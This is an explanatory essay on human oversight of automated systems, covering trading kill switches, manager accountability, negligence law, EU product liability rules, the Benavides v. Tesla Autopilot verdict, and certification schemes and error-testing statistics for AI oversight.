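Whoever is monitoring a bank's trading system needs the authority to stop it. If a faulty update makes the system sell £30 million of bonds a minute, six minutes spent looking for a manager would add £180 million of unwanted sales. Restarting is less urgent, so the bank could reserve that decision for the chief risk officer.

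Staff also need to know what to do besides pressing the button. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven, which made it worse.

The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI "kill switch" in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). British rules on algorithmic trading already require firms to be able to cancel their unexecuted orders immediately, though this does not undo completed trades.

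A single bank's table also cannot cover the effects of many banks acting at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's concern about AI agents at different institutions responding to similar information. If ten banks stopped buying bonds within the same minute, prices could collapse even if each chief risk officer had made a sensible decision. Only a regulator or an exchange could take responsibility for that risk.

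Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence needed to reconstruct it. The bank might have a record of each bond order but not know which version of the supplier's model produced it. Cockburn suggests that regulators could apply a presumption against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. That would give both companies a reason to agree on record-keeping before they sign the contract.

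### What a manager can fairly answer for

The best argument for holding senior managers accountable is that they have the power to change things. The head of the benefits office could hire another reviewer or suspend the software, which the reviewer with 24 seconds per file had no power to do.

However, a manager may know almost nothing about a particular output. The head of markets has not seen order number 31,406, and blaming them for that order alone would be as unfair as blaming the reviewer. The duty to take reasonable steps mostly avoids this problem, because it concerns things the manager could control, such as staffing, testing and the response to earlier errors. Sometimes a bank will cause serious harm without any individual manager being at fault. That seems acceptable as long as the bank still has to explain what happened and pay for any damage it is liable for.

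Personal accountability can also give managers a reason to avoid learning about errors. A manager who receives a monthly error report has to act on it, while one who never asks for a report has fewer warnings to account for. Regulators can weaken this incentive by treating a failure to ask as a failure to take reasonable steps. Abarca's fine suggests that they may take this approach.

A named manager can be as powerless as an overseer. A bank might appoint a "head of responsible AI" and list every model in that person's statement of responsibilities, but leave the budget with the head of markets. The manager would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

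Naming a senior manager as responsible does not protect more junior staff. The FCA's conduct rules apply to almost everyone who works at a regulated firm, except support staff such as cleaners and caterers, and require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. The bank can also discipline or dismiss the trader under its own procedures. If the trader sues for unfair dismissal, a British employment tribunal will ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed them, which leaves the bank considerable freedom. The trader's best defence may be the bank's records of how many alerts appeared during the shift and what other work the trader had to do.

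### Whether senior-manager rules change conduct

There is little direct evidence that the British regime has improved conduct. In a December 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and the Joint Research Centre experiment found that people can be poor judges of their own behaviour.

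A better test would compare misconduct at firms already under the regime with misconduct at similar firms that were not. The timetable allows this to some extent, because banks joined in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. But banks differ from insurers in many ways, and stricter rules may expose more misconduct, which would make the regime look less effective than it is.

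Laboratory evidence suggests that accountability can change how people use automation, but it concerns the person using the system. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable for either. The result gives some support to holding overseers accountable when they have time to check. It is weaker evidence about a chief risk officer, who may not use the system directly and whose decisions may take months to show results.

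## Compensation when oversight fails

Fines on firms and managers mostly go to the state rather than to the people the system has injured. To get compensation, an injured person usually has to prove that somebody was careless, prove that a product was defective, or claim from an insurer that pays first and works out who was to blame later. Having a human overseer can make each of these easier or harder.

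### Three routes for one broken wrist

In the hypothetical London accident, a supervised car turned across a cycle lane and broke a cyclist's wrist while its driver was reading a message. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist must show that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Both should be easy to show if the driver had four seconds to brake, and the motor insurer would then pay. The claim should fail if the car turned only half a second before impact.

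Overseers in offices and control rooms rarely pay compensation themselves, because employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. How much care a court should expect from overseers is less clear. Silva Urdaneta, whose four conditions of control concern negligence claims, reads Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act as possible guides to reasonable care, according to Legal Theory Blog. On that reading, breaching them would not by itself make anyone liable.

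The cyclist could instead sue the company that made the car or its software. A product liability claim requires proof that a defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The defect can be hard to prove because the company usually holds the data that would reveal it.

The third route is the easiest for a victim, but in Great Britain it covers only cars that the government has listed as self-driving. Gardner explains in *Automated Vehicles Act* that the insurer compensates other road users first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. This is separate from the user-in-charge's immunity, which concerns criminal offences.

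Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a cyclist hit by a car listed as able to drive itself, with nobody in the driver's seat, could claim from the insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. If a driver had been supervising the same software and had only half a second's warning, the cyclist would have to prove a defect. In this case, having a driver to protect the public makes it harder for the victim to get compensation. German law mostly avoids this problem because a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries it causes, whether a person or software was driving.

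### How much oversight reasonable care requires

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose and sunk after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand proposed that a precaution is owed if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. He concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the best-known formula in negligence law comes from a case about a missing overseer.

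Suppose a pharmacy chain uses software to check 4,000 complicated prescriptions a year, and the software gets 80 of them wrong. Extra reviewers would cost €200,000 a year and prevent 40 of these errors, each of which causes €8,000 of harm on average. Under Hand's test, the chain is negligent if it doesn't hire them, because the €320,000 of harm they would prevent is more than they would cost.

This result assumes that the reviewers catch half the errors and never make a correct prescription worse. The chain probably hasn't measured either rate.

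| Errors caught | Correct prescriptions spoiled | Net errors prevented | Harm prevented | Owed at €200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 80 | 0 | 40 | €320,000 | Yes |
| 20 of 80 | 0 | 20 | €160,000 | No |
| 40 of 80 | 16 of 3,920 | 24 | €192,000 | No |

To break even, the reviewers must prevent 25 errors, or about 31% of the total. A small test wouldn't show whether they can. If they caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which would put the harm prevented between about €174,000 and €466,000.

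Awkwardly, the test also makes the duty to hire reviewers weaker the worse they are at catching errors. That alone should not let the chain avoid liability, since a court can ask about other precautions. For example, a €15,000 training course using planted errors would be worth its cost if it prevented just two errors a year.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula breaks down when software finds patterns in a scan that no human can see, because the burden of checking its output then "approaches infinity". But the hospital can still hire a clinician to look at the scan for the usual salary, so it seems more accurate to say that the benefit of checking falls to zero. The distinction matters because, even if checking was useless, the hospital may have needed to do something else, such as take a biopsy.

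Htin would hold a deployer negligent for assigning an overseer without designing the work around human limits. After an unexplained harm, a court would also presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor their systems, and deployers would report serious failures to a central database. The database would help courts estimate *P*, but courts would also need to know about the errors that reviewers caught, which a database of failures might leave out.

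Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, and European courts generally weigh cost against risk without using Hand's formula. Still, a firm that has measured how well its reviewers perform can defend its staffing much better than a firm that knows only how many reviewers it has.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's product liability rules from 1985. It makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A firm that develops a product for its own use also counts as that product's manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

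Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A patient who took the wrong dose because of defective pharmacy software could claim against its maker, but the baker who was refused a loan could not claim for lost profits. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim either, so the directive offers little to rejected job applicants.

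A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use, which can include lapses of concentration by a machine's user. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker therefore cannot assume that an overseer will watch a screen perfectly for eight hours.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn unexpected behaviour also remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for compensation. If his lift had learned to close its doors on people's arms, the manufacturer would probably have had to pay. The company whose executive missed a meeting would get nothing under the directive, because it is not a natural person and lost only money.

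The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with the evidence. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
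- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. Htin's summary leaves out the likelihood requirement, which makes the rule sound more generous than it is. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

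The second condition could eventually let patients rely on the AI Act when seeking compensation. If a high-risk medical system had no way to override an output, a patient could argue that it broke a mandatory safety rule and should be presumed defective. Patients cannot make this argument until Article 14 of the Act applies to the system.

The new rules apply only to products that first go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so as of early December 2026 they do not yet cover any product. Member states must change their own laws by the same date. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it crashes in 2030, unless a later modification, such as a software update, is substantial enough to make it legally a new product.

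### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A deployer who failed to monitor a system as instructed, or to suspend it when necessary, could have faced that presumption.

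The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Claims about careless oversight therefore still depend mainly on national law. A patient will be able to use the new directive's rules on evidence when suing the maker of the pharmacy software, but not when suing the pharmacy chain for having too few reviewers, even though the chain may be the only one that knows how many were on duty.

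### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American compensation case involving an inattentive overseer arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing by the parked car.

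According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the car site CarComplaints, McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. He had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. He settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial.

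The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, checked the driver's attention mainly through the steering wheel, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee knew he was responsible for watching the road.

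In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. Tesla owed only its share of each:

- Benavides Leon's family: $59 million × 33% = $19.47 million
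- Angulo: $70 million × 33% = $23.1 million

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million. Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share, the other $86.43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages to punish Tesla rather than to cover a loss, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did a group of business associations. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

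Part of the appeal concerns how to calculate Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that she should have used Tesla's $42.57 million share. It adds that, under her approach, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters also want the court to remove the punitive damages, or at least limit them to the amount of compensation.

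| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Cap equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

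The court could also order a new trial or reduce the jury's estimate of the losses.

### Whether naming an overseer protects anyone else

In Florida, the driver's fault cut Tesla's compensation bill by two thirds. The EU directive treats a bystander's claim differently. If a defective product and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall. On the jury's figures, a manufacturer in the EU would owe the two families the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. (European courts usually award far less for such losses, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.)

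The manufacturer can pay less when the injured person was also at fault. If the same defect injures an inattentive driver and a cyclist, the cyclist can recover in full while the driver may get little or nothing.

Requiring a human overseer can still protect the maker, because it affects whether the product counts as defective. A car sold as needing constant supervision isn't defective merely because someone has to supervise it. The parties then argue about whether the design makes supervision realistic, and the Florida jury had to answer much the same question.

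The Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict could discourage companies from adding features that save lives, since Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. This concern is serious if the features prevent more crashes than they cause. But software that steers well makes it tempting to look away, which drivers without Autopilot know they can't do without leaving the road. It seems fair to expect the company that creates this temptation to guard against it. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

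Naming an employee as overseer gives a deployer even less protection, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence. Hiring an independent contractor as overseer may help more, since firms are not normally liable for a contractor's negligence. The deployer could still be negligent if it chose a bad contractor or allowed too little time for review, such as 24 seconds per file.

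### Who holds the logs

Both sides can use records of alerts. Tesla says in its motion that McGee's car gave him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash, which suggests that he ignored them. But according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months for ignoring warnings, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. A strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that the warnings weren't working on him and that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

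These records help only if the injured person can get them. According to a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla indexes the data "snapshot" that a car sends after a crash so that the company can search for a particular car or trip. But The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla did not produce the snapshot from McGee's car until a hacker had recovered it for the plaintiffs. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. According to Tesla's motion, Judge Bloom found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, though she let the jury hear about the episode.

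In October 2025 a judge in what appears to be a separate Florida case found that Tesla had deliberately ignored two orders to hand over documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company produced 123,000 pages of reports, photographs and videos in July 2025, 22 months after the first order. Few injured people could wait that long or pay experts to review it all.

Drivers can also lose evidence, because insurers often scrap badly damaged cars. The lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask for the car to be kept until someone has established what happened (Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025)).

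Under the EU directive, courts presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer withholds evidence or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But defendants have to disclose only the evidence at their disposal. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, while the AI Act lets a deployer delete most logs after six months. If the patient sues only the software's maker, the directive does not require the pharmacies to hand over their record of overrides. The patient would therefore be wise to ask the pharmacy chain to preserve that record straight away.

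If a case settles, even good records may never reach a courtroom. In 2026 Tesla settled a case about a pedestrian's death in Arizona that involved its Full Self-Driving software (Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*), and another about a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement spares a family years of appeals, but no jury decides whether the driver, the software or both were at fault.

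## Certification and trust frameworks

A trust framework is a set of published rules, roles and checks under which an outsider can vouch for an organisation or a system. Courts examine how well people supervised a system only after someone has suffered harm, but buyers, passengers and patients need some evidence beforehand. Few of them can inspect the software or watch its overseers at work, so they mostly have to rely on an outsider who has done so.

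### From the rule-setter to the public register

The UK's trust framework for digital identity services has its legal basis in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which also rewrote the country's rules on automated decisions. For example, a firm might check the identity of new tenants for letting agents. Its software compares a selfie with a passport photo, accepts clear matches and sends doubtful ones to an employee. The letting agents cannot tell whether that employee studies the photos or just clicks "accept".

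The government writes the rules for identity services, including rules on security, fraud and document checks. UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial. An accredited certifier then audits the identity firm against the government's rules and issues a certificate, which allows the firm to apply to join a public register. The letting agent needs to check only this register.

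The certifier returns for surveillance audits. The government must remove a firm from the register if the firm loses its certificate, and may remove one that is breaking the rules. Without the threat of removal, a firm would have little reason to keep paying its reviewers after the first audit.

The letting agent is still relying on rules they have probably never read. If the rules don't limit how many doubtful photos one employee may check in an hour, a firm can pass every audit while giving an employee four seconds per photo. The scheme is also voluntary, so a firm missing from the register may be careful but not have applied.

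### Products, management systems, people and companies

A seller who calls its AI "certified" may mean several things. A product certificate covers the design. For example, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU member state, might certify software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. It may have checked that a radiologist can dismiss a flag, but not whether the hospital has only one radiologist covering three sites at night.

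A management system certificate covers an organisation's policies and routines. An ambulance service with one for its use of AI has probably written down who oversees the call software and how it trains them. It might keep the certificate even if its supervisors miss half the software's errors, as long as it follows its own procedure for handling such failures.

Certificates of personal competence can come closer to measuring oversight. In the EU, airport staff who read X-ray images of bags must be certified and must renew their certification at least every three years. Many X-ray machines also insert images of guns or bombs into the pictures of real bags, record whether the screener reacts, and reveal within seconds that the threat was fictional. The airport therefore gets a running count of misses from ordinary shifts. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, would keep planted errors out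 of live use, but an airport can plant them fairly safely because the screener learns the truth so quickly. An ambulance service would find this harder, since a fake heart attack could distract the supervisor from a real one.

An operating licence concerns the company that runs the system. The British licence for a no-user-in-charge operator, for example, is meant to show that a company is fit to oversee driverless journeys, so it can cover the control room staff as well as the car. Losing the licence would also harm the company more than losing most certificates, because the company would have to stop those journeys.

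### Which AI systems an outsider has to check

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before its provider puts it on the market or into service. This is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the type of system largely determines who carries it out:

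| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that sorts emergency calls, ranks job applicants or scores credit | The provider |
| Face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Face recognition without such standards | A notified body |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

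If a face recognition system needs outside assessment and the police or immigration authorities will use it, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

For the ambulance service's call software, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The mark therefore isn't evidence that anyone else has tested the override button. A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part by looking for its identification number next to the mark.

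It seems odd that face recognition at a stadium may need an outside assessor when software that decides who gets an ambulance does not. The main defence is that notified bodies couldn't assess everything at once. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses listed in Annex III, but has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

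Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, providers follow the medical device procedure if their software is both a medical device and a listed high-risk use, such as sorting patients in an emergency department. The regulation also lets manufacturers add high-risk AI to a product without losing any option they have under product law to avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards.

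The Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already assess products check the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to such products. Notified bodies that want to continue will need to be designated under the AI Act, and manufacturers could have to wait for assessments if many bodies apply late.

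### What presumption of conformity means

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

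Suppose the call software has to stop in a safe state, and the provider meets this requirement by having it treat every call as urgent. Without a standard, the provider must persuade an inspector that this is safe. If a standard applied, the provider could instead show that it had followed the relevant clause and passed the test. The presumption would cover only what the standard covers, and it wouldn't show that the ambulance service had trained its supervisors.

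A standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Before then, following it may be good practice.

### Two missed deadlines and the first cited standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The standards bodies missed both the April deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

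EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to be ready. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the EU cited it. BSI, the British standards institute, advertised a presumption of conformity in its press release *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) on 23 July, 12 weeks before the standard gained legal effect.

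A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. The October 2025 draft of the standard, parts of which appear in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), explains "quality" as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. It has headings on staff competence, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

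EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, rather than Article 14, on human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) states that EN 18286 addresses measures on human oversight, but this is true only in the sense that a provider needs procedures for meeting the duty to make oversight possible. How long a supervisor needs to stop a wrong decision is a matter for a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The EU has not yet cited any standard that covers human oversight.

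This gap would affect face recognition first. A provider can assess such a system itself only if it has applied standards covering the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. If the rules applied today, every provider of face recognition would need a notified body to assess its system.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. The human oversight standard came out in draft in August 2026, so at the same pace it would be ready in August 2027. That would leave less than four months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, which is little time to redesign a control room's software. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

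Even the finished standard is unlikely to specify how many supervisors an ambulance service must employ. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. It also calls for reproducible tests. A standard could therefore require a provider to measure how quickly people can stop the software, but leave staffing to the deployer.

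### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify

Organisations that want a certificate sooner can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. It covers organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so both the ambulance service and its supplier could apply. An accredited certifier audits the organisation, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns at least once a year.

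An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for covering the Act's quality management duty because the two differ in their overall aims and in what they mean by "risk". The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to the company's own goals, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the standard's definition, a software company could treat a lawsuit as the main risk from a missed heart attack and buy insurance, which would not protect the patient.

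BSI (2026) finds that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with authorities, and that organisations can choose which of its controls to apply. The standard may still help a company organise its work, and a supplier that holds the certificate has at least let an outside auditor examine it.

AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, combines a testing framework with a software toolkit. A company runs technical tests of a system's fairness, robustness and other properties, and answers questions about its processes. AI Verify covers human oversight through those questions. The company might describe who can intervene and cite a manual, but the toolkit doesn't measure whether that person catches errors. AI Verify is voluntary and has no pass mark.

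| Scheme | What it examines | Who checks | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management | The provider, or a notified body where the Act requires one | Yes, for quality management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certifier | No |
| AI Verify | A particular system and the processes around it | Usually the company itself | No |

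An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more independent than a typical AI Verify report but reveals less about any one system. A hospital choosing software could sensibly ask for both. It could also ask how many errors overseers caught in tests, because neither scheme requires that figure.

### The Ombudsman and the committee's closed meetings

The people who draft the human oversight standard will influence who pays for oversight. If the standard lets providers leave more risk to customers' staff, providers will spend less on redesign and customers will need more control room supervisors. The public has little access to information about which companies argued for which wording.

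Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients the consultants represented, and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings are not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

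The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is only slightly reassuring, because the result depends on who answered, and an "independent" consultant may have clients in the industry. A headcount also doesn't show who had the time to write the drafts.

In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her finding that standards go through a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency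 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission or the standards bodies to follow her suggestions. Experts may speak more freely and change their minds more easily when they discuss drafts in private. This is a reasonable argument for private discussion, but a weaker one for withholding the names of the experts' employers and clients, because publishing those names would help readers judge the standard without disclosing who said what.

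### No misses in 60 planted errors

Suppose a certifier tests how well an ambulance service's supervisor catches errors by planting 60 of them in recorded calls, and the supervisor catches them all. The certifier still shouldn't certify that this person never misses an error, because someone who misses a few per cent of errors could also catch all 60 with some luck.

If the supervisor's true miss rate is *p*, and each error is an independent test, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

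(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a supervisor catches all 60 errors in a test, the result supports a claim that the supervisor misses no more than about one error in 20. A shortcut for calculating this limit when a test has no misses is to divide 3 by the number of errors, which here gives 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the certifier needs the supervisor to catch all of 299 planted errors, or all but one of 473. Even a very good supervisor could easily fail to catch all 299, since someone who misses only 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of doing so.

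The test also takes a long time if it resembles real work. In the earlier example, the software made 24 errors in a shift of 1,200 calls. At that rate, a supervisor would need two and a half shifts to encounter 60 errors and about twelve and a half to encounter 299. The certifier could make the errors more frequent, but that would make them easier to catch.

The service could instead test 20 supervisors on 15 errors each. If they caught all 300, that would be good evidence that the group's average miss rate was below 1%. It would be much weaker evidence about any one supervisor, who could still be missing up to 18%. The service could use this result to support a claim about its control room, but not to certify each person in it.

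Either way, the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and wrongful overrides would need a separate test.

### Paperwork, paying clients and changing software

Critics complain that certifiers check paperwork rather than performance. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased.

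EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years to manufacturers whose quality systems they assess. These visits work well for finding hidden materials, such as silicone, but less well for detecting inattention, since a supervisor will pay more attention with an auditor in the room. Access logs are better evidence of how supervisors work on an ordinary day, provided the auditor examines enough of them. If staff never open the file in 5% of cases, an auditor who samples 30 cases has about a 21% chance of missing every case in which the file was not opened.

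The provider of the ambulance software may assess itself, so no notified body has to carry out yearly surveillance audits. A public authority can investigate, but it also has many other products to monitor.

Certifiers also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Accreditation helps, because a certifier that loses it may lose its business, and accreditation bodies can watch certifiers carry out audits. But an experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid matters too. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and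 the plants then polluted less.

Pollution is easier to measure than attention, so the results might not carry over fully to AI. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Still, the results are a good reason to have a regulator or a central fund choose and pay certifiers, at least for systems that can kill people. This would be a big change from the AI Act, which lets most providers that need a notified body choose which one to use.

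Software can also change after a certifier has approved it. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to systems that continue to learn are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. For instance, the provider of the call software could plan to retrain it every month, as long as it missed no more heart attacks than before in a fixed set of test calls. This exemption is sensible because repeating the whole assessment each month would discourage improvements.

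But such a plan tests the software, not the supervisors, who may be slow to learn where the new version goes wrong. The service couldn't repeat a test lasting twelve and a half shifts after every monthly update. It could run a shorter test on the kinds of call the update affects, but the result would be less certain.

Incident reporting can reveal problems that the audits missed, as the ruptured implants did. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. But when a supervisor catches a dangerous error in time, there is usually no serious incident to report. A regulator that hears of three deaths can't tell whether supervisors missed three dangerous errors out of four or three out of 400, unless the ambulance service has also counted the errors they caught.
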